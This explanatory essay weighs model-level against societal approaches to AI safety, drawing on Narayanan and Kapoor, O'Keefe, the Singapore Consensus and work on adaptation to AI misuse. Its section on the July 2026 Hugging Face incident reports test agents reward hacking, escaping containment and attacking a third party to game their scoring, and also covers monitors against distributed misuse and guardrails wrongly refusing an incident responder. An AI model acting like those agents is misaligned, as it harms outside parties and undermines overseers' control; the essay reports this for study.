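# Resilience and Societal Adaptation as Definitions of AI Safety

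## What it means to define AI safety by society rather than by models

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Most work in the field concerns model-level safety, which treats safety as a property of a model's behaviour, including what it refuses, what it outputs and what it does when tested. Since 2024 a number of researchers have argued that safety should also, or even mainly, be judged by how well a society can prevent, absorb, detect and recover from the harms that AI brings. They use "societal adaptation" to mean changes outside the model that reduce the harm a given capability does, and "societal resilience" to mean a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. These researchers differ in what they want, and their separate claims are easily mistaken for a single one.

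A voice-cloning model can use a short recording of someone speaking to produce any sentence in that person's voice. Two countries may have the same model but handle telephone orders to transfer money differently. In one, the bank hangs up and calls the customer back on the number it has on file, while in the other, the clerk recognises the voice and sends the money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts worked on, documents the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlighted the review's finding that many of the tools cost little or nothing, need no technical skill and let the user stay anonymous.

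The model is equally safe in both countries if we test it alone, since it is the same file with the same refusals, but not if we count the stolen money. Suppose, for illustration, that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts in each country, for $5,000 each, and that one attempt in five succeeds where no bank calls back. That country loses $1 million. If calling back stops 95 per cent of the frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, the other country loses $50,000. If the developer then changes the model so that it blocks half of all attempts, the change saves $500,000 in the country without call-backs and $25,000 in the country with them. The change is worth making in both countries, but its value depends on what the banks do.

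### Models, safeguards and the spread of capabilities

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set the strength of the connections between the model's internal units. People mostly use AI systems, which combine one or more models with an interface, content filters and other parts.

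A safeguard is a measure a developer applies to a model or its interface to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter that screens what users type and what the model returns. A voice-cloning service might require proof of the speaker's consent. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards have improved, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

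A filter around the model also works only as long as the developer runs the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such open-weight models bring large benefits to research and to users with little money, but the developer no longer controls how they are used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small team with access to the weights can remove some safeguards cheaply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls open release one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

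Even without open weights, capabilities spread, a process known as diffusion. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls as chips and training methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing costs. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. The price of building a leading model has meanwhile risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, because the standard for a leading model keeps rising. More recently, Semafor reported in *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) that in August 2026 Z.ai was about to release an open-weight model that, by the company's own account, rivalled the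 best Western models in cybersecurity.

Diffusion matters to the definition of safety because a test measures one model with one set of safeguards, while a society has to deal with the capability from every model that has it. Someone who wants to misuse the capability will go to whichever model supplies it with the fewest obstacles. A careful developer can therefore have a model that is safe in the usual sense while voice fraud rises in the same country.

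The harms also differ in kind. Misuse is harm that a person intends, like the fraud above. An accident is harm that nobody intends, as when a bank's voice assistant mishears an amount and empties an account. Systemic harm comes from the wide use of AI across a society and need not involve any single failure. For example, a familiar voice on the phone may stop being evidence of who is calling, or employers may hire fewer beginners. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. It still needs a separate name because the normal response to an accident, switching the system off and repairing it, is no longer available.

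The call-back example is a case of misuse that suits the societal view, because the fraud is frequent enough for banks to learn from it, the defence is cheap and familiar, and the bank can refund the customer. Arguments that hold for this example may not hold for the other kinds of harm, or for misuse on a much larger scale.

### Three claims

The statement that AI safety depends on society can mean any of three things, and what supports one often doesn't support the others.

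The complement claim is that model-level safety should be combined with societal measures. The developer should keep the safeguard, and the banks should also call back. The claim depends only on the premise that safeguards are sometimes missing or fail, which few people dispute.

The relative claim is that whether a model is safe to release depends on the society receiving it. Suppose a regulator will tolerate losses of up to $100,000. The model then passes in the country with call-backs even without the safeguard, but fails in the country without them even with the safeguard, because losses there still come to $500,000. This claim is stronger because it changes release decisions and requires someone to measure a society's defences as well as a model's behaviour. It is also hard to apply to open weights, because a developer who publishes a model releases it in both countries and has to decide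 which country's defences to judge it against.

The priority claim is that most effort should go into society's defences rather than into models. It concerns where the next dollar or researcher would do most good, so whether it holds depends on costs and effects that differ from one harm to another. In the country without call-backs, introducing them would save $950,000, while the safeguard alone would save $500,000. This comparison seems to favour call-backs, but it excludes the cost of the calls, which would fall on the banks and their customers rather than on the developer.

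The priority claim does not follow from the relative claim, although the two often appear together. If a society has weak defences and is slow to build them, the relative claim is a reason to hold the model back or to put more work into its safeguards. A person can accept that safety is relative to society and conclude that, for most societies at present, developers should be more careful.

Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make the complement claim, calling for adaptation alongside capability-modifying interventions, their term for measures that change which AI capabilities developers create or who can get them. Bengio and colleagues also make it, arguing that risk management will probably fail to prevent some incidents, though their review recommends no particular policy. Tse and colleagues make the relative claim. They count societal resilience among the four dimensions for setting an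 open-weight model's margin of safety, so the same capability can fall on either side of the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come closest to the priority claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they hold that defences against misuse must lie "primarily" outside models. In reply, Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes a version of the complement claim, that some measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings.

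The two stronger claims are limited in scope. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to other failures. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic harm out of the risks they identify, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse than closed release does. Both claims have therefore been worked out mostly for misuse and, in Tse and colleagues' framework, for accidents. Bernardi and colleagues, who make the weakest of the three claims, include loss of control as one of their three worked examples.

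### The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The complement claim quickly went from a proposal to a common view, as the two editions of the *Singapore Consensus* partly show. The *Singapore Consensus* is an agenda for technical research on AI safety that came out of conferences in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026. Each conference had more than 100 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society.

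The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their creation. Societal resilience received one paragraph, at the end of the chapter on control and just before the references. That paragraph called for research on strengthening economic, biological and information-security infrastructure, on how institutions and norms can adapt to AI systems that act autonomously, and on coordination after incidents. These topics fit poorly in that chapter because the same edition defined control as monitoring a system and intervening so that it behaves as desired, whereas a measure such as a city's plan for restoring its power supply does not change how any AI system behaves.

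In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar with its own chapter. They wrote that the growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents shows that prevention alone is insufficient, and that resilience "complements prevention". They also pointed to open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. Once a model's weights are public, they argued, nobody can rely on prevention alone.

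Some of the new chapter's material has been moved from elsewhere. In 2025, monitoring the AI ecosystem (tracing which models, data and agents are in circulation and what people do with them) and verifying the identity of AI agents were both classed under control. They now appear in the chapter's first and third parts. The middle part, on incident response, has changed more clearly. It adds goals that were missing from the single paragraph of 2025, including shifting the balance between attack and defence towards defenders, teaching the public to recognise AI-made scams and propaganda, and helping institutions recover from disruption. The tone is also firmer. The 2025 paragraph began with the form that future disruptions might take, whereas in 2026 the contributors tell readers to expect some incidents and systemic harm from frontier AI even with safeguards in place.

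The contributors did not go on to redefine safety. In 2025 they explained "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which are all properties of a system. The opening of the 2026 edition drops that explanation, but the stated scope is still technical research that makes AI more trustworthy, excluding policy research, and three of the four pillars still concern AI systems. The priorities address both AI systems and society. Against biological weapons, for instance, they include filtering weapons-relevant material out of training data and screening commercial DNA orders.

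The document also doesn't support the priority claim. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 edition that the contributors disagree about how to rank the research objectives. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger incentives to use them. Their complaint is that model-level and organisational safety have been neglected, and it would be strange to respond by moving the effort elsewhere. The *Consensus* is evidence of what a large and varied group will sign. It doesn't establish whether resilience measures reduce harm, and the 2026 edition lists many of them as research still to do.

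### Whether anyone would give up model-level safety

The alternative definition adds to work on models, which none of these researchers is willing to stop. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to interventions on capabilities, and they recommend, among other things, testing models before deployment and releasing them in stages. Tse and colleagues ask for more conservative triggers in the capability tests that precede an open release, because the developer loses its other means of control afterwards.

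Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in safety work on models, although their essay's title makes them the most likely to be read as dismissing it. They say their point is "not that red teaming or aligning models is useless". (Red teaming is attacking a model to find its weaknesses; aligning it means training it to behave as intended.) They accept that refusal by the model is the right defence against a few harms, including child sexual abuse material, and otherwise say that safety depends on context "to a large extent". O'Keefe's objection to blanket statements that exclude either models or society therefore applies more to the essay's title than to its text. The remaining disagreement is about how much each level matters and which harms a model can recognise from the request alone.

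As its defenders use it, the societal definition of AI safety covers who has a given capability and what defences exist when someone uses it, as well as the model's behaviour. A developer can test the model's behaviour before release, but the other two factors are largely outside the developer's control and can change after release even if the model does not.

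## The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Developers test a model before release to find out whether the model is safe. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that with few exceptions nobody can answer that question by studying the model alone. They were writing mainly about misuse, which for them includes students who cheat on their homework as well as criminals. Their essay is informal, but the argument has roughly four steps:

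1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts outside the model, such as who is asking and what that person will do next.
2. The model lacks those facts, and an attacker can withhold them.
3. A model that decides from the request alone will therefore refuse harmless requests, fulfil harmful ones, or both.
4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mostly outside models.

The misuse Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind needs no trick, because the attacker asks for something the model is supposed to provide. The more familiar complaint is that safeguards break. Users sometimes trick a model into ignoring its training, but Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix that.

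### Emails, biology and true statements

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the only way to make a model refuse to write any phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. A phishing email gets its recipient to open a harmful link or attachment, but its text may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are in the attached file. An honest colleague would write the same thing. The harm is in the file, which the attacker never shows to the model.

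The second case, help with biological weapons, combines two separate points. The first is that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be attacker has harder problems, such as obtaining materials, keeping cells alive and spreading the result. This point concerns how much a model adds, and it would hold even if the model had every relevant fact about the user. The second is that most of the questions an attacker would ask belong to synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping one. Only the second point supports step 2, and "most" still allows for some questions that few honest people ask, which a model could refuse with little effect on legitimate users.

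The third case is disinformation. Even if a developer trained a model that never produced a false statement, someone running a campaign against vaccines could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. If that is right, a perfectly truthful model would not prevent the more damaging kind of campaign.

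Besides child sexual abuse material, their exceptions include memorised copyrighted text, because such output is objectionable however it is used. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They corrected the essay but added that refusing to generate any nudity is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, since it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

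The correction in the footnote describes a case in which steps 1, 2 and 3 all hold and it is still sensible for the model to refuse. So step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. It also needs the premise that the model's mistakes do more harm than the misuse its refusals prevent, or that some other defence works better.

### What a filter costs

An invented example illustrates the missing premise. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests to write an email, 100 of which are for phishing. The developer adds a filter that catches 90 per cent of the phishing requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. The filter stops 90 phishing emails, lets 10 through and blocks 9,999 legitimate requests. It blocks about 111 legitimate requests for each phishing email it stops because phishing is rare among the requests.

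The example overstates what a filter can do. If phishing requests read exactly like honest ones, no filter can block 90 per cent of the phishing requests and only 1 per cent of the honest ones. Blocking 1 per cent of all requests would stop one phishing email on average, and stopping 90 would mean refusing 899,910 honest requests.

The filter may still be worthwhile despite the 9,999 refusals. If each one wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the developer imposes a cost of $111 for every phishing email stopped. The filter is worth having if the average phishing email does more than $111 of damage, assuming the attacker gives up rather than rephrasing the request or trying another model.

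The filter prevents less harm when there is another defence. Suppose email scanners at the receiving end already stop 95 of the 100 phishing emails, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the five they miss. The filter then prevents 4.5 harmful emails instead of 90, but its refusals cost the same, so each prevented email costs more than $2,200. The scanners also have an advantage over the model because they can examine the link and the attachment.

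Step 4 therefore depends on somebody outside the model having the missing facts and being able to act on them easily. That is plausible for email, since scanners and blocklists have been improving for a couple of decades, but less obvious for biology. A company that sells laboratory supplies sees only a small part of what a customer is doing, and the damage from one missed case could be large enough to justify many wrong refusals. The argument gets weaker as the possible harm grows and as the outside defences get worse, and neither depends on what a model can infer from a request.

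### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

The essay ends with four recommendations. The first, which restates step 4, is to put defences where attackers use a model's output, such as the recipient's inbox. The second is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. Here Narayanan and Kapoor concede that closed models may have one safety advantage, because the developer can monitor what users ask and identify malicious use afterwards.

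Their third recommendation is to change red teaming so that it gives defenders time to prepare. They want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, for example by building a system that carries out every stage of a hack. They think it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes".

This creates an incentive problem, so the fourth recommendation is that outside parties should lead the testing. If a developer finds that its model produces dangerous text, it can retrain the model and avoid bad press. But if it finds that the model is useful for hacking and can't fix this in the model, it would have to admit to releasing it anyway, so it does better not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an OpenAI study of biological threats, which compared users of a language model with users of the internet but didn't test whether AI helps anyone to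 obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment. They don't assume that outsiders are neutral either, and note that a few effective altruist organisations had funded much of the early evidence on biological risk.

### O'Keefe's reply, and safety upstream and downstream

Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with several of the essay's points, and his title means only that it "sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level".

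This reply concerns the move from step 3 to step 4, not the two premises. A person can accept that a model lacks context and makes mistakes in both directions, and still want it to refuse certain requests, as the case of intimate images shows. O'Keefe also changes the question from what safety is a property of, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's title, to where to intervene. These questions can have different answers. For example, the safety of a road depends on its drivers, weather and surface, but a council that controls only the surface should still repair it.

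Safety engineers were arguing about context long before language models existed. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two traditions. Downstream safety means assessing a whole system where people will use it. Upstream safety, which developers of leading models mostly practise, means assessing general capabilities, such as helping with a cyber-attack or evading human control, whatever the application.

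The argument's main example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Nobody could choose between these controls by examining the robot alone.

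Some engineering standards allow engineers to assess a component apart from its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. They give the example of an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. An engineer who assesses the motor out of context has to consider all of these arrangements rather than just the one in the actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so assessing it out of context should be much harder.

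All this supports step 1 for accidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor left largely to others. Step 1 also has some experimental support. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice radiology questions under different conditions, such as with and without good supporting evidence. The conditions explained more of the variation in high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence than model family did. The best condition used evidence written by people who could see the correct answers, so a hospital shouldn't expect to do as well.

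Step 2 doesn't hold in every case. A hospital wants the model to have the relevant facts and will supply them if it can, and a factory has no reason to hide the maintenance schedule from its robot. In both cases the operator controls the context. In phishing, the missing fact is the user's intention, which the user has a reason to conceal. The radiology result therefore shows that context matters to safety, but not that a model must remain ignorant of it, and this weakens the case for moving defences elsewhere.

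McDermid and colleagues don't reach step 4 either. They want tests of a general-purpose model to inform safety assessments of the systems that use it. For instance, developers know that models perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car would then ask specific questions, such as whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could cause a crash. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, with one module for evidence about the model and another for evidence about the surrounding system. On this view, a model's test results are necessary but never sufficient for judging safety.

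They also doubt that adding a second model to check the first can make a system safe. If both models learned from the same data, they are likely to share weaknesses and may fail at the same time. An outside check is more useful when it fails for different reasons than the model, as an email scanner does.

### Watching accounts instead of requests

Step 2 describes a model that receives one request at a time. A company that hosts a model can see all the requests from an account, which may number in the hundreds, and can sometimes match them with an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves and consider this kind of detection much easier than building safety into a model.

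Suppose the 1,000,000 requests in the earlier example come from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and one account sends all 100 phishing requests. The filter now flags requests instead of refusing them. An honest account collects about one flag on average, and the phishing account about 90. If the company investigates every account with at least 20 flags, it will find the phisher and almost nobody else. The filter is no more accurate, but it now inconveniences almost no honest users.

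The result depends on two convenient assumptions. The first is that the filter's mistakes are random, but a debt collector who writes urgent emails all day might be flagged as often as a criminal. The second is that the phisher uses a single account. An attacker who opens 100 accounts and sends one phishing request from each, among ordinary requests, will look much like any other customer.

Researchers have begun work on attackers of this second kind. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that retains information between conversations, using 50 hacking tasks split into pieces and hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one, the monitor caught 85 per cent of the attacks while flagging 4.3 per cent of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor had to flag 9 per cent of the harmless conversations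 to catch as many attacks. This is an improvement, but 4.3 per cent would still be 43,000 of every million harmless conversations, and attacks on a commercial service are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred. The paper concludes that the method helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

Monitoring therefore weakens step 2 without removing it, and only for models that a company hosts, not for open-weight models that people run themselves. It is also unclear whether monitoring counts as "outside the model", because a monitor is separate from the weights but the developer still builds and runs it. Evidence that monitoring works is a reason not to rely on the model's own refusals, but it does little to show whether banks, email providers or laboratories should take more responsibility for safety.

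An episode from July 2026 suggests that missing context is still a practical problem. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had discovered an intrusion and wanted to analyse its logs with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because the logs contained many real attack commands. The company wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data in-house.

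This is one company's account of one week, but it closely matches the prediction in step 3. A defender and an attacker send the same text, and a filter that checks only the text blocks both. The account also shows that a wrong refusal can do much more harm than wasting a dollar's worth of somebody's time. Providers could reduce the problem by verifying security teams in advance, but the missing fact, who sent the text, would again come from outside the model.

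### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the intrusion in that case came from OpenAI's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) during an internal test of their hacking ability. No human directed the intrusion. The test gave each agent a piece of software to break into, inside an environment meant to isolate the agent from the internet and other agents. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible.

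METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation. The test's designers had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. On 8 July agents began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board, and within five days roughly 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

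The agents seem to have been trying to cheat. Many had already worked out the answers they were supposed to get by hacking, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

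Step 1 holds in this case. Breaking into a practice target and breaking into a company's servers may take the same skills, and whether it is a test or an attack depends on who owns the machines. But step 2 fails, because no user was hiding anything and the agents had the relevant fact. METR found agents that joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Others reached the same judgement and declined to take part. More context wouldn't have helped the agents that went ahead, because the problem was what they did with the context they had.

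The breach does not establish that safety is a property of models, because OpenAI blames both its models' behaviour and the absence of safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case, more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says that its monitor, which scans what models write as they reason, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach had it been running. If so, the same model can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on the instructions, software and monitoring that the developer adds. These are OpenAI's own figures, and METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

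OpenAI's remedies also involve both the model and its surroundings. The company is isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring more of them. It is also training its models to stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of change to the model to do little against misuse. If Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) is right, the researchers who examined the incident regard such changes as unavoidable, because they think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July incident was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users'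 intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

The incident does not refute the argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in their 2024 essay, because they limited it mainly to misuse and said it applies less strongly to some other failures, including reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and OpenAI gives it as a main cause of the attack. The incident does undermine the general statement in the essay's title, along with any policy that extends an argument about phishing to agents that act without a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor considered misuse the biggest source of worry about AI safety in 2024, but an argument limited to misuse now covers a smaller share of the subject.

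The incident also complicates their advice on red teaming, which was that testers should build powerful offensive systems to give defenders early warning. OpenAI was running its test partly to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the test harmed a third party. A tester who follows the advice today needs either some assurance about how the model will behave during the test or a very secure place to run it.

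Their call for outside testers looks better, though the first large example shows how hard independence is to arrange. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

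## Societal adaptation: reducing harm after a capability has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in March 2024 that defences against misuse must lie mostly outside models, but they gave no general method for finding such defences. Bernardi and colleagues proposed one in May 2024, in a paper revised in January 2025. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Certain people already have the capability, but a society can still change how often they use it harmfully, how often the harmful use succeeds, and how much damage follows.

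### From development to impact

The method divides the path from an AI system to its effects into five steps:

1. Development: somebody builds a model that has the capability.
2. Diffusion: more people gain access to the capability.
3. Use: somebody does something with it that could cause harm.
4. Initial harm: the use does its first, direct damage.
5. Impact: the first damage leads to further losses.

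Capability-modifying interventions affect how a capability is developed and how it spreads, while adaptation takes both as given and acts on what follows. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence prevents or reduces the initial harm from that use, and remedy limits the impact once that harm has occurred.

The choice of remedy depends on the distinction between initial harm and impact. When a thief steals a banking password, the theft is the initial harm and the empty account is the impact. If the bank freezes the account before the thief empties it, the customer keeps the money even though the bank failed to protect the password.

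Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the paper, had helped develop a shorter chain a year earlier. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts interventions into those that modify capabilities, those that mitigate harm and those that respond to harm afterwards. Its chain covers only intentional harm, while the five-step version also covers unintentional harm.

### Spear phishing, step by step

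In spear phishing, an attacker researches a particular person and writes them a message that seems to come from someone they trust, which used to take skill and time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested several kinds of email on 101 volunteers. Ordinary scam emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself each got 54 per cent. So even in 2024, criminals without expert skill could get as many clicks as experts. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

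*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by Bernardi or a co-author, describes a hypothetical system that could largely automate such emails for financial scams. At the development step, the developer could try to train the model not to write them. Anderljung and Hazell expect this to work poorly, partly for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor later gave and partly because a motivated attacker could retrain the model. At the diffusion step, the developer could keep the weights private, log suspicious requests and cut off users who keep making them. These measures help until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

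Once the capability has spread, the remaining measures are adaptation. For avoidance, the post suggests laws against this use, visible enforcement and better detection of misuse, so that would-be attackers expect to get caught. For defence, it suggests better spam filters and campaigns to make people more suspicious. For remedy, insurance or compensation can return some or all of the money if someone's login details are still stolen.

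Anderljung and Hazell also thought that the best measures against spear phishing might come late in the chain. For example, a mail filter can check whether the sender's address closely resembles one in the target's contact list. It doesn't need to detect whether an AI wrote the message, so it protects equally well against messages written by people.

These measures may not work in practice. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites findings that existing detection systems did not reliably catch emails that AI agents had rephrased. Many companies also train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails and giving a lesson to anyone who falls for one. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), recent studies of this practice contradict each other, and in some of them employees did better without the training. Security software often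 checks links and blocks automatic downloads, so a click does not necessarily lead to a theft, and the 54 per cent figure should not be read as a rate of successful fraud.

### Elections, infrastructure and loss of control

Bernardi and colleagues work through three further cases in the same way.

| Case | Initial harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Voters hold false beliefs about the election that they would not otherwise hold | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Public awareness; records of where content came from; detection tools | Rerun the election; investigate openly |
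| Cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Services go offline or suffer lasting damage | Prosecute across borders; find intruders before they act | Use AI to find and patch weaknesses; share information about attacks | Backup power; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, without effective human oversight | Limit automation in some roles until the systems prove trustworthy | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles; share incident reports |

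Remedies differ greatly in how much harm they can repair. A country can rerun an election, and the paper cites reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, though it advises caution and strong evidence first. But a second vote does little about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake when voters can no longer tell the difference. Remedies take effect late in the causal chain, but much of the spending on them has to happen earlier. For example, a hospital has to install its backup generator before an attack on infrastructure.

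Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A company hands decisions to an AI system because the system seems better or cheaper than its managers. Other institutions do the same, and eventually the work becomes so hard for people to check that they use AI auditors too. The paper proposes that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up companies. This assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so, but they would have lost it in the most severe version of the case, which the paper says could be an existential catastrophe.

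### Three reasons for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons to want adaptation even when a developer could withhold the capability instead.

As it gets cheaper to train a model with a given capability, more developers in more countries can do so, and a restriction has to cover them all. This is a reason to prepare for many people having that capability, but it is compatible with tight control of the newest and most expensive models, which few companies can afford to build.

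Safeguards are also sometimes missing or fail, even on closed models, because a thief who steals the weights can remove them. This is an argument for a second line of defence, and the paper acknowledges that the same argument applies to adaptation.

Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell weigh these effects by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that value it destroys. If the product is above one, the harm prevented is greater than the legitimate value lost. For the email filter discussed earlier, this gives the same break-even ratio of about 111 to one.

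Anderljung and Hazell expect later interventions to be better targeted, because more facts are available by then, including what the user did with the model's output. But adaptive measures can also hinder legitimate activity. Call-backs delay legitimate payments, proof of humanity burdens people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a law against election fakes may catch satire. The third reason therefore favours adaptation only where the adaptive measure is better targeted than the restriction. Anderljung and Hazell still recommend restricting capabilities where later measures work poorly, where the potential harm is very large, or where the restriction hardly affects legitimate users.

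### How much harm remains

A simple formula connects the three kinds of adaptation:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × loss per harm

Avoidance lowers the number of uses, defence lowers the chance that a use does harm, and remedy lowers the loss from each harmful use. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 spear-phishing attempts a year, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected loss is $1 million. If avoidance cuts attempts by 20 per cent, to 8,000, defence cuts the success rate by 50 per cent, to 1 per cent, and remedy cuts the loss per theft by 30 per cent, to $3,500, the expected loss falls to $280,000. The three cuts add up to 100 per cent, but each applies only to what the others leave, so 28 per cent of the original loss remains.

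Now suppose that a better model makes attempts five times as common. The criminals make 40,000 attempts instead of 8,000, and the expected loss is $1.4 million, or 140 per cent of the starting level. Without adaptation it would have been $5 million. The measures still prevent 72 per cent of the harm, but the country is worse off than when it began. This happens whenever attempts rise to more than about 3.6 times their original number.

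Cars show the opposite outcome. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving lowered the danger per vehicle faster than traffic grew. The post shows that total harm can fall while use rises, but not how much adaptation contributed, because it does not separate the effects of these changes from one another or from other causes.

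*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts estimates into a formula of this kind for nine kinds of cyberattack, splitting the number of uses into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025, and one of the largest increases in the volume of attacks. Murray and colleagues stress that the results are illustrative. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating security experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Nine human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and they expected a much larger increase in risk than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. Given that much disagreement, a fivefold increase, or any other single figure, is not reliable as a forecast.

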